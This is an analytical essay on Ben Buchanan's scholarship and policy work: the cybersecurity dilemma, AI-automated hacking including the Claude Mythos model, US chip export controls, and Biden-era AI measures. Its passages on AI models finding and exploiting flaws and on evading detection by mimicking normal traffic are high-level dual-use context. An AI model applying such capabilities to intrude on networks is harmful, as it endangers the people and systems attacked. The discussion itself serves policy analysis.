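# Ben Buchanan on AI, state power and national security

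## Buchanan's career and his account of how states use hacking

Ben Buchanan is an American scholar of cyber operations and artificial intelligence (AI). He studied at Georgetown University, took a doctorate in war studies at King's College London and held a research post at Harvard. By 2020, according to MIT Technology Review's *Ben Buchanan*, he was teaching at Georgetown and directing the CyberAI Project at its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. He then spent all four years of the Biden administration in the White House, where his posts included Special Adviser for AI, and he now teaches at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. He also advises Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and "other cyber and AI companies", as he disclosed in a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's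 *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*.

Before he turned to AI, Buchanan wrote mostly about governments hacking one another. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) is about how this could start a conflict that neither side wants, and *The Hacker and the State* (2020) covers what governments can achieve by hacking.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. John Herz described the problem in the 1950s. Robert Jervis added in the 1970s that it is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and states cannot distinguish offensive preparations from defensive ones. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan argues that hacking makes this distinction very hard to draw.

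Buchanan starts with the attacker, who must tailor a cyber attack to one particular network if it is to do serious, targeted damage. That takes access to the network, reconnaissance inside it and sometimes trials on a replica. By contrast, a state can build a missile at home and send it abroad when war comes. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), which Buchanan wrote with the political scientist Fiona Cunningham, gives the example of Stuxnet, the code that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Stuxnet followed months if not years of spying on Iranian systems, and it would have been useless against centrifuges in North Korea. So a government that wants even the option of striking a rival in a future war has to break into the rival's networks well ahead, during peacetime, and stay there.

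States can also have purely defensive reasons to break into foreign networks. The best example in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Chinese hackers were stealing from American networks, and the NSA's defenders asked for help from Tailored Access Operations, the unit that breaks into foreign systems. The unit got into five of the computers the hackers launched their operations from, and took information on future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials, as well as the source code of new tools. The defenders could then block attacks before they arrived.

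If the other side finds the intruder, its officials have to guess why foreign code is in an important network. It may be there for ordinary espionage, as a contingency plan for a war that never comes, for defensive reconnaissance, or to open an attack. The same access serves all of these purposes, and the purpose can change without any outward sign. Buchanan points out that the hackers who wiped computers at the oil company Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than a defensive intruder would have had. If officials find the intruder during a political crisis, when both sides are searching their networks hardest, they may decide it is prudent to assume the worst and strike first.

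They also have to work out who the intruder is. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Buchanan and Thomas Rid of King's College London argued that attribution is a matter of degree and depends on the skill, time and political will a government puts in. They argued that analysts have to combine technical evidence with a judgement about the organisation and motives behind an operation.

Buchanan thought states could ease the dilemma but not escape it. He recommended better basic defences, trust-building between the most capable powers, and gestures of good faith that require sacrifice. For example, a government could reveal the "zero-days" it holds (flaws that a program's makers do not know about), giving up a means of attack so that everyone can fix the flaws.

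### Whether intrusions escalate

Specialists liked the book's account of how hacking works but were less sure about its argument that a discovered intrusion could lead to armed conflict. *Roundtable 10-6*, in which Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018) discussed the book with Buchanan, is still a good guide to the disagreement. Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto observed that states hit by disruptive attacks or large espionage campaigns had done nothing, imposed sanctions or responded covertly. He cited war games in which American officials and officers avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because they seemed too weak. Lindsay also argued that hacking is so useful for collecting secrets that an intruder has good reason not to waste his access on sabotage, and that a victim who knows this has less to fear.

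Buchanan conceded that no state had ever answered a cyber attack with a military strike, but replied that officials do misread intrusions. In 1998, senior American officials feared that computer break-ins at the Pentagon were the prelude to a crippling blow from Saddam Hussein's Iraq. The culprits were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old. The case shows misperception, but nothing escalated, so it is not evidence that misperception leads to escalation.

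Later research has mostly supported Lindsay's view. For the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019), Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano presented a thousand adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel with an imaginary crisis between two nuclear-armed rivals. They varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose a cyber response. They concluded that cyber options tend to help avoid escalation, because people who can harm a rival through hacking are less inclined to use military force. However, members of the public may not choose as leaders would. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan's *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023), a chapter of their book on the subject, examines the historical record of American dealings with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It finds little support for the idea that espionage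 campaigns create security dilemmas or cause escalation. *Cyber Effects Perspectives*, from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise finds no case of a state answering a cyber attack with conventional force.

All this is strong evidence against any claim that intrusions routinely push states towards war, but much weaker evidence against the narrower claim about a crisis between great powers. The United States and China have had no military crisis since they acquired serious cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s, so there is no such case to study. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022), an essay on a possible war over Taiwan, makes this objection to the reassuring studies, arguing that they give no basis for confidence about a confrontation between two nuclear-armed peers.

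Buchanan and Cunningham had already retreated to roughly this position in 2020. They reviewed American and Chinese leaders' statements, doctrine and procedures, and concluded that the risk of inadvertent escalation "cannot be dismissed". They admitted that someone else could read the same evidence as showing no risk, but rejected that reading, partly because they had found no sign that China had thought the problem through. Their conclusion seems fair, but it is much weaker than the book's. It also does not answer Lindsay's complaint that nearly all the real cases in the book come from outside the kind of crisis in which the danger would arise.

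### Shaping and signalling

Break-ins rarely lead to war, but Buchanan argues in *The Hacker and the State* that governments still find hacking useful for shaping, though it is poor for signalling. A state signals when it tries to change what a rival chooses to do, for instance by mobilising troops or sending an aircraft carrier. It shapes when it changes the situation itself, often in secret, by stealing a weapon's design or reading a negotiator's mail. Buchanan uses the comparison of a card game, in which hacking suits a player who wants to steal a card or stack the deck but does little to change how the other side plays its hand. He repeated the comparison in April 2026 in another podcast interview, ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*.

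The reasons follow from the earlier book. A threat works only if the target sees and believes it, but a hacker who reveals his access prompts the victim to shut him out. The ambiguity that makes a hidden intrusion frightening also makes it a poor way to send a message, because the victim cannot tell what the intrusion means, let alone what would make it stop.

Russian hackers' two blackouts in Ukraine are a hard test of this view, because a blackout is one of the most visible things a hacker can cause. In December 2015 the hackers cut the power manually. They had spent a long time learning the power companies' networks, and then several operators acted at once in what Buchanan calls a "beautiful symphony". According to an after-action review that he and Cunningham quote, the attackers' strength was this patient reconnaissance, not their tools. A year later the hackers returned with Crash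 Override, malicious code they had written to attack Ukraine's industrial control systems automatically. It could in principle have hit many more sites, but by Buchanan's account the attackers botched the operation, and the power was out for about an hour.

The blackouts make more sense as shaping, or as practice for it, than as signals. Moscow attached no public demand to either one, and neither visibly changed Kyiv's behavior. In twelve months the attackers went from an operation that needed many skilled people to a tool that might be used again. But the attacks also gave defenders a chance to study the code. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, told ChinaTalk that in the full-scale war since 2022, hackers opened with an attack on the satellite company Viasat but did not really exploit it, and that destructive cyberattacks have mattered much less than electronic warfare.

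Jensen and Valeriano see more signalling in the record than Buchanan does. They point to June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone and Washington responded with a limited cyber operation instead of an air strike. They interpret the operation as a message that kept the crisis under control. But press reports at the time said it targeted a database that Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers, so it may also have made those attacks harder to carry out. The case suggests that Buchanan's line between signalling to a rival and limiting what it can do is less sharp in practice than in his card-game analogy, particularly when a government wants its rival to know who was responsible.

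### What AI changes

Buchanan and colleagues at CSET examined AI's effect on hacking in *Automating Cyber Attacks* (2020). They started from a 2016 talk by Rob Joyce, then head of Tailored Access Operations, on how his unit thought about its work. Joyce described a hacking operation as a sequence of steps in which the hacker studies the target, gets in, stays in undetected, moves through the network to what he is after, and produces an effect, such as copying data or breaking something. Buchanan and his colleagues concluded that AI could, at least in theory, help at each step.

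In 2020 the words "in theory" were an important qualification. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a hacking competition for machines in 2016, the best humans were far ahead. Even in late 2025, Buchanan said there was "a long way to go", though he noted that Google's Big Sleep system had found important zero-days and that Anthropic had reported a Chinese operation in which AI carried out key parts on its own.

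A few months later he thought the theory had largely come true. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It found flaws in code that all the major operating systems and browsers run. One had been in software that its developers regarded as secure for 27 years, and others had survived millions of automated tests. Buchanan ranked the model close to the best human experts or above some of them. He also pointed to a test in which Mythos carried out a simulated network intrusion that would have taken a person ten hours, and said that the CSET conclusion of 2020 was now "far more robust". Sulmeyer, who joined him for the interview, expected AI to help most with staying hidden, because a model can imitate normal network activity and adapt as it goes, and least with the final effect.

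Buchanan observes that the most powerful cyber attacks were automated even before hackers used machine learning, which is a reason to expect automation to do more than save labour. Stuxnet spread by itself, and so did NotPetya, the 2017 Russian attack that did more than $10 billion of damage. Crash Override was an attempt at an automated attack on a power grid. He thinks Mythos, or the model after it, might succeed where the Russians failed.

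Buchanan's view of how states use hacking has not changed. He thinks that having an AI model that finds software flaws might give a state some prestige, or even a little deterrent value, but that a government planning to use it for attack would keep quiet so that nobody looked for the flaws it had found. It would use them for espionage and for "pre-positioning", which means gaining a foothold in networks it might want to attack later. This is plausible, and it is the behaviour he warned about in 2017. If AI lets more states plant more hidden intruders, and lets defenders find more of them, officials will more often have to guess what an intruder intends, the problem described in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, and will have less time to do it. Buchanan did not draw that connection in the interview, but it follows from his premises.

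Some readers will discount his verdict because he advises Anthropic, the company that built the model. He and Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump White House, cited Mythos in a *New York Times* article calling for audits of AI developers. *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile piece in the newsletter The Dossier, called the article "paid advertising in op-ed form". The newspaper had disclosed that Buchanan was an outside adviser to Anthropic, but the newsletter only inferred that he is paid.

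An older complaint concerns his time in government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Georgetown kept paying his salary while he worked at the White House, and that the government reimbursed it. His old employer CSET got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to the president and senior staff. His view that states use hacking to shape events predates Anthropic, so this link to the company can hardly explain it. But much of his praise of Mythos relies on Anthropic's own account of the model, so it needs other evidence to support it.

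### Whether defence wins in the end

Buchanan hopes that AI will eventually favour the defender. He argues that a machine that finds every flaw is most useful to software developers, because they can run it before they release anything. In late 2025 he spoke of reaching a "defense-dominant world", though only after "a substantial transition period".

In the 2018 exchange, Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argued against *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that there may not be a single balance between offence and defence. She said the balance depends on the particular attacker and defender, and that a well-run organisation with current software is in a different position from an old industrial plant. Buchanan agreed, adding that officials' beliefs about the balance matter more for the security dilemma than the actual balance does. If Slayton is right, the claim that "defence wins" may become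 true for Google but not for a rural hospital.

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's attempt to get through the transition safely. The company gave about 40 organisations, including Apple and Google, early access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws before rivals built a similar model. Buchanan said that releasing it to everyone would clearly have helped attackers. Anthropic promised to report after 90 days on what had been fixed. Buchanan compared the project to the American government's process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. It also resembles his 2017 advice to give up zero-days, except that a company is now giving them up.

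Sulmeyer proposed a sensible test, which was whether, after six months, the partners had patched 10,000 or so serious flaws and whether that had made intrusion harder. The second question matters more, and by autumn 2026 intrusion had not become harder. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is more than seven times the daily rate, and investigators suspect AI in many cases. In early December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world.

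These attacks do not look much like the ones Buchanan had in mind. The British agency found them faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones, so a plan to keep the best model away from them, even if wise, could not have prevented most of these attacks. But Buchanan and Sulmeyer also insisted in April that familiar measures, such as disconnecting a plant's office computers from its machinery, would still work, and the British finding supports them.

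The autumn's events also make an old criticism look stronger. Nina Kollars, another of the 2018 reviewers, thought that Buchanan paid too much attention to states and too little to the skilled individuals who can disrupt a whole network. He answered that states have powers no individual can match, and that new hacking tools tend to spread from governments to everyone else, a pattern he had described in an earlier paper. But Mythos came from a private company, and by April Buchanan himself was worrying about terrorists, who, unlike spies, have good reason to draw attention to their attacks.

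Progress toward the long-run hope of provably secure code has been faster than Buchanan expected. Asked whether anyone could ever be sure that code was secure, he pointed to formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program has some property. He imagined companies shipping proven code in five or ten years, perhaps sooner with AI's help, but said "we are nowhere near that right now". Six months later, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. The proof for a single operating-system kernel, seL4, had once taken 20 person-years.

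The proofs cover less than the phrase "secure code" suggests. One of them shows that single-threaded test programs built from a particular library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which rules out a common kind of flaw but not others. Still, Buchanan had called formal methods "fairly limited" in April, and proofs for 123 libraries go far beyond that. Getting better code into use is a separate problem. Some of the vulnerable software in service today comes from companies that no longer exist, so nobody is left to issue a patch. Power grids and water systems can run for months or years between shutdowns, and their operators cannot stop them every week or two to install an update.

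## Why he sees computing power as the basis of national strength in AI

Buchanan expects that other countries will eventually build models as capable as Mythos. But he told ChinaTalk that export controls, meaning government limits on selling goods abroad, would delay them for a while because training such a model takes so much computing power. He was not sure how long the delay would last. This prediction is based on a view he held before he joined the government, that computing power, or "compute", matters more than anything else to a country's strength in AI.

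### The AI triad

In *The AI Triad* (2020), a paper for CSET, Buchanan summarised modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The data are examples, the algorithm is the procedure that adjusts a model until it does well on them, and computing power, above all from specialised chips, does the arithmetic. His example is GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. Its engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They built a model with about 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, to predict the next word in a sentence. Powerful computers then ran for days, gradually adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions. Computer scientists had long divided the subject this way, and Buchanan offered the division to policymakers as a guide.

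Data, algorithms and computing power can partly replace one another. A better algorithm reaches the same accuracy with fewer calculations, and a smaller model trained on more text can match a larger one trained on less. Developers who run short of human writing can use computing power to generate artificial examples.

Governments need different tools to influence data, algorithms and compute. They affect data through privacy law and what they publish. Research funding and visas matter most for algorithms, because researchers produce them. Data and algorithms are both hard to keep from a rival, because anyone can copy a file or read a paper. Compute comes from physical machines that very few companies can make, and a government can subsidise the machines or block their export.

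Between 2018 and 2020, Buchanan became convinced that compute was the decisive input, as researchers worked out the scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. In a 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's error in predicting text was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, provided that data and model size grew too. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11 per cent, and the next 11 per cent cut takes ten times as much again. These small cuts have gone with large gains in what models can do, so a country has to keep multiplying its supply of chips to stay in front. The scaling laws are only observed patterns and could fail, though Buchanan said in late 2025 that they had held for five years.

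### The 2020 argument for acting on compute

Buchanan applied this to the United States and China in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an essay he published in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 2020. He thought computing power mattered more than data, which politicians and marketers liked to call the new oil. If they were right, China would have an advantage, because its bureaucracy gathers so much data.

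His first premise is that compute drives progress in AI. OpenAI had calculated that the compute used to train leading systems grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Chips had become faster, engineers had learned to run more of them at once, and designers had made chips specially for machine learning. Without this growth in compute, he argued, GPT-3's data and algorithm would have been useless.

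He argues that the supply chain for compute is narrow because the best chips are difficult and expensive to make. A new factory cost more than $20 billion, and that cost was doubling every four years. Some of the machines inside cost more than $100 million each.

The United States and its allies also controlled the chokepoints in chip production. American companies dominated chip-design software, and the leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together had more than 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment. China had been trying to build a competitive chip industry since 1977 but still imported 84 per cent of its chips.

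Buchanan concluded that the allies could slow China's AI by withholding chips or the machines that make them. He thought the machines were the more promising target, because Chinese chipmakers might grow to fill the gap left by Western chips, but China was less likely to be able to build the machines itself. He warned that the opportunity was probably closing.

The premises about the supply chain have held up well. The step from "AI needs compute" to "a country with less compute will fall behind" is doubtful because, on Buchanan's own account of the triad, such a country can make up some of the difference with better algorithms or data. The main dispute about the policy that followed is over how much it can make up.

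### Democracies and autocracies

Buchanan also had a political reason for wanting America and its allies to lead. He and Andrew Imbrie, a colleague at Georgetown, set it out in their book *The New Fire* (2022). They describe three outlooks on AI. Evangelists hope it will benefit everyone, for instance through science and medicine. Warriors see it as a source of military power that democracies have to compete for. Cassandras warn about dangers such as biased and unreliable systems and machines that help dictators stay in power.

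Buchanan and Imbrie argue that AI does not naturally favour autocracies. Autocracies do have considerable advantages, since they can collect data without asking, use it to watch their citizens, and order companies to help their armies, while American engineers can refuse to do military work and sometimes do. But Buchanan and Imbrie argue that democracies have allies, attract foreign talent and control most of the chip supply chain. They think democracies can use AI better than autocracies, but only if they choose to invest in it and to set limits on its use.

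This is a claim about what democracies could do, so events can hardly refute it. It also depends on how well autocracies direct their technology companies, which Buchanan admits he does not know. In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that he would love to find out how closely companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek work with the Chinese state.

### The chip controls of October 2022

At the White House in 2021, Buchanan joined a small group of officials who already agreed with him about compute. He has named Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins among them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on a WIRED report, adds Jason Matheny and notes that several of the people behind the export controls on chips had worked at CSET at the same time. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, listened to them, and in September 2022 he said in a speech that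 America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. On 7 October the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.

The chip controls also applied to foreign companies. McGuire explained how in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Nobody can make an advanced chip without some American technology, so Washington claimed authority over any chip made with it, wherever the factory was. The first Trump administration had used this authority against a single Chinese company, Huawei. Biden's officials extended it to all of China for certain kinds of chips.

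All this happened a month before ChatGPT came out. Officials justified the controls by pointing to nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and Buchanan maintains that those reasons were true and sufficient. He thinks the policy made sense whether or not anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any cognitive task at least as well as people. But he also said in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that he had been convinced of the importance of the most advanced AI since before he entered government. McGuire was less sure. He saw a strong possibility that the scaling laws would hold, and thought the controls were worthwhile either way.

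The officials made a technical mistake in defining a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, slowed that connection and sold China chips that were otherwise nearly as good. In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped using connection speed as a criterion and added a limit on "performance density", a chip's computing performance relative to its area. Buchanan says he would have used that measure from the start and would have acted sooner to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. The administration did not restrict it until December 2024, in a rule he did not work on.

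He has mixed views about the controls on chipmaking machines. In office he told CSIS that he was proud of how the Netherlands and Japan had joined the American controls, though he took no personal credit. A year later he said that Washington could have used its claim over American technology to impose a near-blanket ban without negotiating, and that he would have liked to move faster. This weakness in the policy is surprising, since in 2020 he had called the machines the most promising target.

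### The controls under Trump

Buchanan expected the Trump administration to keep most of Biden's policy on competition with China. The administration has gone back and forth on chips. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from exporting the H20, a chip designed to fit within Biden's limits. Three months later it allowed sales again, as Becher (2025) reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 it agreed to sell China the much more powerful H200. It also declined to enforce a system for controlling where AI chips went around the world, which Biden had introduced in his last days in office. McGuire calls the policy "incoherent" and points out that, under the administration's own AI plan, America must keep AI compute from its adversaries.

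It is unclear how many AI chips China has received. The U.S. government approved exports of more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, but they are marked "Approved, not shipped" in its records (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

The administration has also closed some gaps in the controls. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them, confirmed that a seller needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is in China, wherever the buyer is. For 18 months before that, Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without a licence, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), though Trump officials dispute that there was a gap.

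In November the department moved to restrict remote access to American chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in other countries' data centres instead of buying. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, names Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling such access. The new rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It takes effect in February 2027, after a 90-day delay reported in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

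A rule on chip exports does not cover data centres inside the United States. McGuire pointed out earlier in 2026 that a Chinese developer could legally train a model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill discussed in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, would let the government control such remote access too.

### How well the controls have worked

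America leads in AI models, but only by months, and all the estimates are rough. Sullivan put the lead at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, said six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. The Cipher Brief's critical essay *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts it at two to three months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider estimated that the gap shrank from 18 months after ChatGPT to nine, grew to 12, and was perhaps six by summer 2026.

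The gap in compute is much larger. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 per cent. McGuire estimates that Huawei will produce at most 4 per cent as much AI computing power this year as Nvidia. Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and under Huawei's own plans its best chip will be 17 times worse in two years.

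Chinese companies are about six months behind, though by Kahl's figures they have only a seventh of the compute. That is hard to explain if compute alone determines who leads. Part of the explanation is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. Chhabra thinks that without it the American lead would be closer to 18 months. In terms of the triad, Chinese developers are replacing compute with data that American compute produced. Chhabra's employer sells the kind of model these developers copy, so he has an interest in this explanation, but McGuire also thinks distillation helps China keep up.

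The Chinese company DeepSeek had already raised doubts about the controls in early 2025 with a strong model that it said had cost very little to train. McGuire was not surprised. He suspects the real cost was closer to $500 million, and he says the controls were always meant to hurt more as leading models came to need more chips. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough chips to train a leading model in a reasonable time, unless America sells it more.

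Schneider defends the focus on compute on different grounds. He argues that rivals can copy a model, so what matters over ten years is how much AI a country can run, and serving a model to millions of people takes far more compute than training it. He puts the rest of the world's advantage over China at 10 or 12 to one. Sullivan agrees that China makes only about 4 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, but says that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 per cent. The two may be measuring different things, but their estimates are hard to reconcile. If Sullivan is even roughly right, China gets far more compute through these routes than from its own factories, and enforcing the chip limits matters more than adjusting them further.

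Buchanan said the best counterargument he "never heard" while in government was that Washington could not make the controls work, because the bureau responsible is "chronically underfunded". He rejects this argument because he thinks the government could build the capacity. Perhaps it could, but after four years it has not. The record on chipmaking equipment is no better. Schneider told him that equipment exports to China had doubled after the controls began, and that officials would restrict one Chinese factory but not the one across the street.

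Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Buchanan had worried about something similar in 2020. Huawei's output suggests that this has not yet happened in chip production, though Chinese developers may well have learned to do more with each chip because of a shortage. The best evidence that the controls have had some effect is that Chinese AI companies keep complaining about a lack of compute, as McGuire notes. The controls have probably slowed China down, but nobody can say by how many months.

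Buchanan says that a lead in compute at most "buys us time", and that if America wastes that time, "we get zero points". He thinks compute helps most in the competition to build the best models, but the United States must also win customers around the world and get its security agencies to use the technology. China is doing well with customers. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times, according to The Cipher Brief.

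This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the policy depend on how people use a lead of a few months. Chhabra gives the example of hacking, where he thinks a lead of six to nine months matters a great deal. Project Glasswing was an attempt to use such a lead for defence, but AI-assisted attacks were still rising by the autumn.

### Wright's objection

Robert Wright, who writes the NonZero newsletter, objects to the goal. In April 2026 he listened to Buchanan and Sulmeyer discuss Mythos and noticed that neither mentioned a possible international agreement on AI cyberweapons. Wright (2026) argues in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one* that America and China face some of the same dangers. Terrorists could get hold of AI hackers that copy themselves, and the damage could cross borders. Or one government could mistake a computer failure for the start of an attack and hit back.

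He also thinks the lead could cause a war. The closer AI came to giving the leading country complete dominance, the more reason China would have to strike first, perhaps at Taiwan, where factories make the advanced chips that China cannot buy. Wright compares this to missile defence. President Nixon signed a treaty limiting it because a shield that made one side feel safe could have made nuclear war more likely.

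Much of this is close to Buchanan's own earlier work. He described accidents like the mistaken counterattack in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, and Wright's worry about the lead is a security dilemma too. American officials see the chip controls as protection, but Chinese officials can easily see them as an attempt to keep their country weak. The same chips can train a medical model or a weapons system, so neither government can judge the other's intentions by looking at its data centres. In 2017 Buchanan recommended gestures of good faith that require sacrifice. He now favours a "maximalist" approach to keeping ahead, and he did not try to reconcile the two positions in the April interview.

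There are still good reasons to want a lead in AI. Some country will have the most powerful models first, and Buchanan thinks it would be "so much worse for the world" if that were China. He doubts that Beijing would have offered a model like Mythos to defenders, and expects it would have used the model for spying. A country that is well ahead can also slow down for safety more easily than one with a rival close behind.

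An agreement also needs a willing partner. McGuire says Biden's officials considered managing AI jointly with China and rejected the idea. The officials believed Chinese leaders saw arms control as something America had used to defeat the Soviet Union, and they expected the United States to give away technology and get little back. McGuire would still welcome cooperation on narrow safety problems, as when Washington quietly worked with Moscow on devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sebastian Mallaby, who was interviewing him, had just returned from China, where he found academics and company leaders more interested in AI safety than McGuire's account suggests.

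Wright is more persuasive about terrorists than about a Chinese first strike. His first-strike argument assumes more dominance than a six-month lead gives, and a war over Taiwan could easily destroy the factories. Buchanan doubted that international norms would help much, "especially when it comes to non-state groups". Such groups do not sign treaties, but governments that distrust each other can still work together against them.

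Sullivan, who backed the controls in 2022, now wants to keep the lead and warns of a "race to the bottom" in which neither country takes the necessary steps on safety. He does not think China is ready to agree on slowing the most advanced AI, but he believes the two countries will need some diplomacy to get through this period.

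## The AI measures he worked on in the Biden White House

The chip controls dealt with China, but Buchanan then worked mostly on AI in the United States and what the federal government could ask of the American companies that build it. He had been director for technology and national security on the National Security Council before becoming special adviser for AI in June 2023. He later worked with the White House chief of staff's office.

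Buchanan's part is hard to separate from everyone else's because the main documents came out under the president's name and he nearly always says "we". He told CSIS that the same people wrote the administration's main AI documents. He credits Alondra Nelson and the White House science office with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of aims from October 2022, and calls his colleague Elizabeth Kelly "a key partner in the executive order". Sullivan and Bruce Reed, another of Biden's most senior aides, gave the work political protection.

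His role in a few measures is clearer. He told ChinaTalk that in 2023 he was "a big advocate" of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which DARPA tested how well machine-learning systems could find software flaws. In May 2024 he took part in talks on AI with Chinese officials in Geneva. In his last weeks in office he worked on how to get enough electricity to American data centres.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

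In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Harris called the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House. Officials then worked with the companies on a set of promises, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made public in July. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Apple joined a year later.

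The companies promised to test their systems for security threats, bias and discrimination before releasing them, and to let independent experts do some of the testing. They also agreed to invest in cybersecurity, guard against insider threats, share what they learned about risks, and label AI-generated content with watermarks or similar methods.

The Verge Today pointed out that a company faced no consequences for breaking these promises. Buchanan responded in a June 2024 interview, Washington AI Network's *White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan*, that the companies had made them to the public as well as to the president. He said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing long reports on how they had tested each major model, so anyone could hold them to account.

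That is true up to a point, but an outsider who reads such a report cannot easily tell what the company left out. When the interviewer asked whether the companies were telling him everything, Buchanan said, "I'm sure no company is telling the government everything."

### Executive Order 14110

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required any company training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) to tell the Commerce Department and hand over the results of its safety tests. A president cannot create a new power by executive order, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct industry and collect information from it for national defence.

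Suppose a company has 25,000 AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 10^19 operations a second, so reaching 10^26 operations takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. With 100,000 such chips it takes 29 days. No publicly known model had used that much computing power when Biden signed the order, so the duty would apply to the next generation of models.

Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the measure "doesn't limit" what companies can develop. The new AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, was to publish guidance on how to test a model, such as how to check whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The department would then use that guidance to write the questions companies had to answer.

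Most of the order instructed the government itself. Each large agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, and the president's budget office had to write rules for how agencies outside national security used AI. The health department produced guidance on algorithms that discriminate against patients. For uses of AI in health care, housing and finance, the administration relied on existing regulators, on the principle that whatever is illegal without AI is illegal with it. In July 2024 agencies reported that they had finished every task due in the first 270 days on schedule, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Buchanan often cites this record, which shows that agencies could move quickly when the chief of staff cared but does not show whether the guidance changed anyone's behavior.

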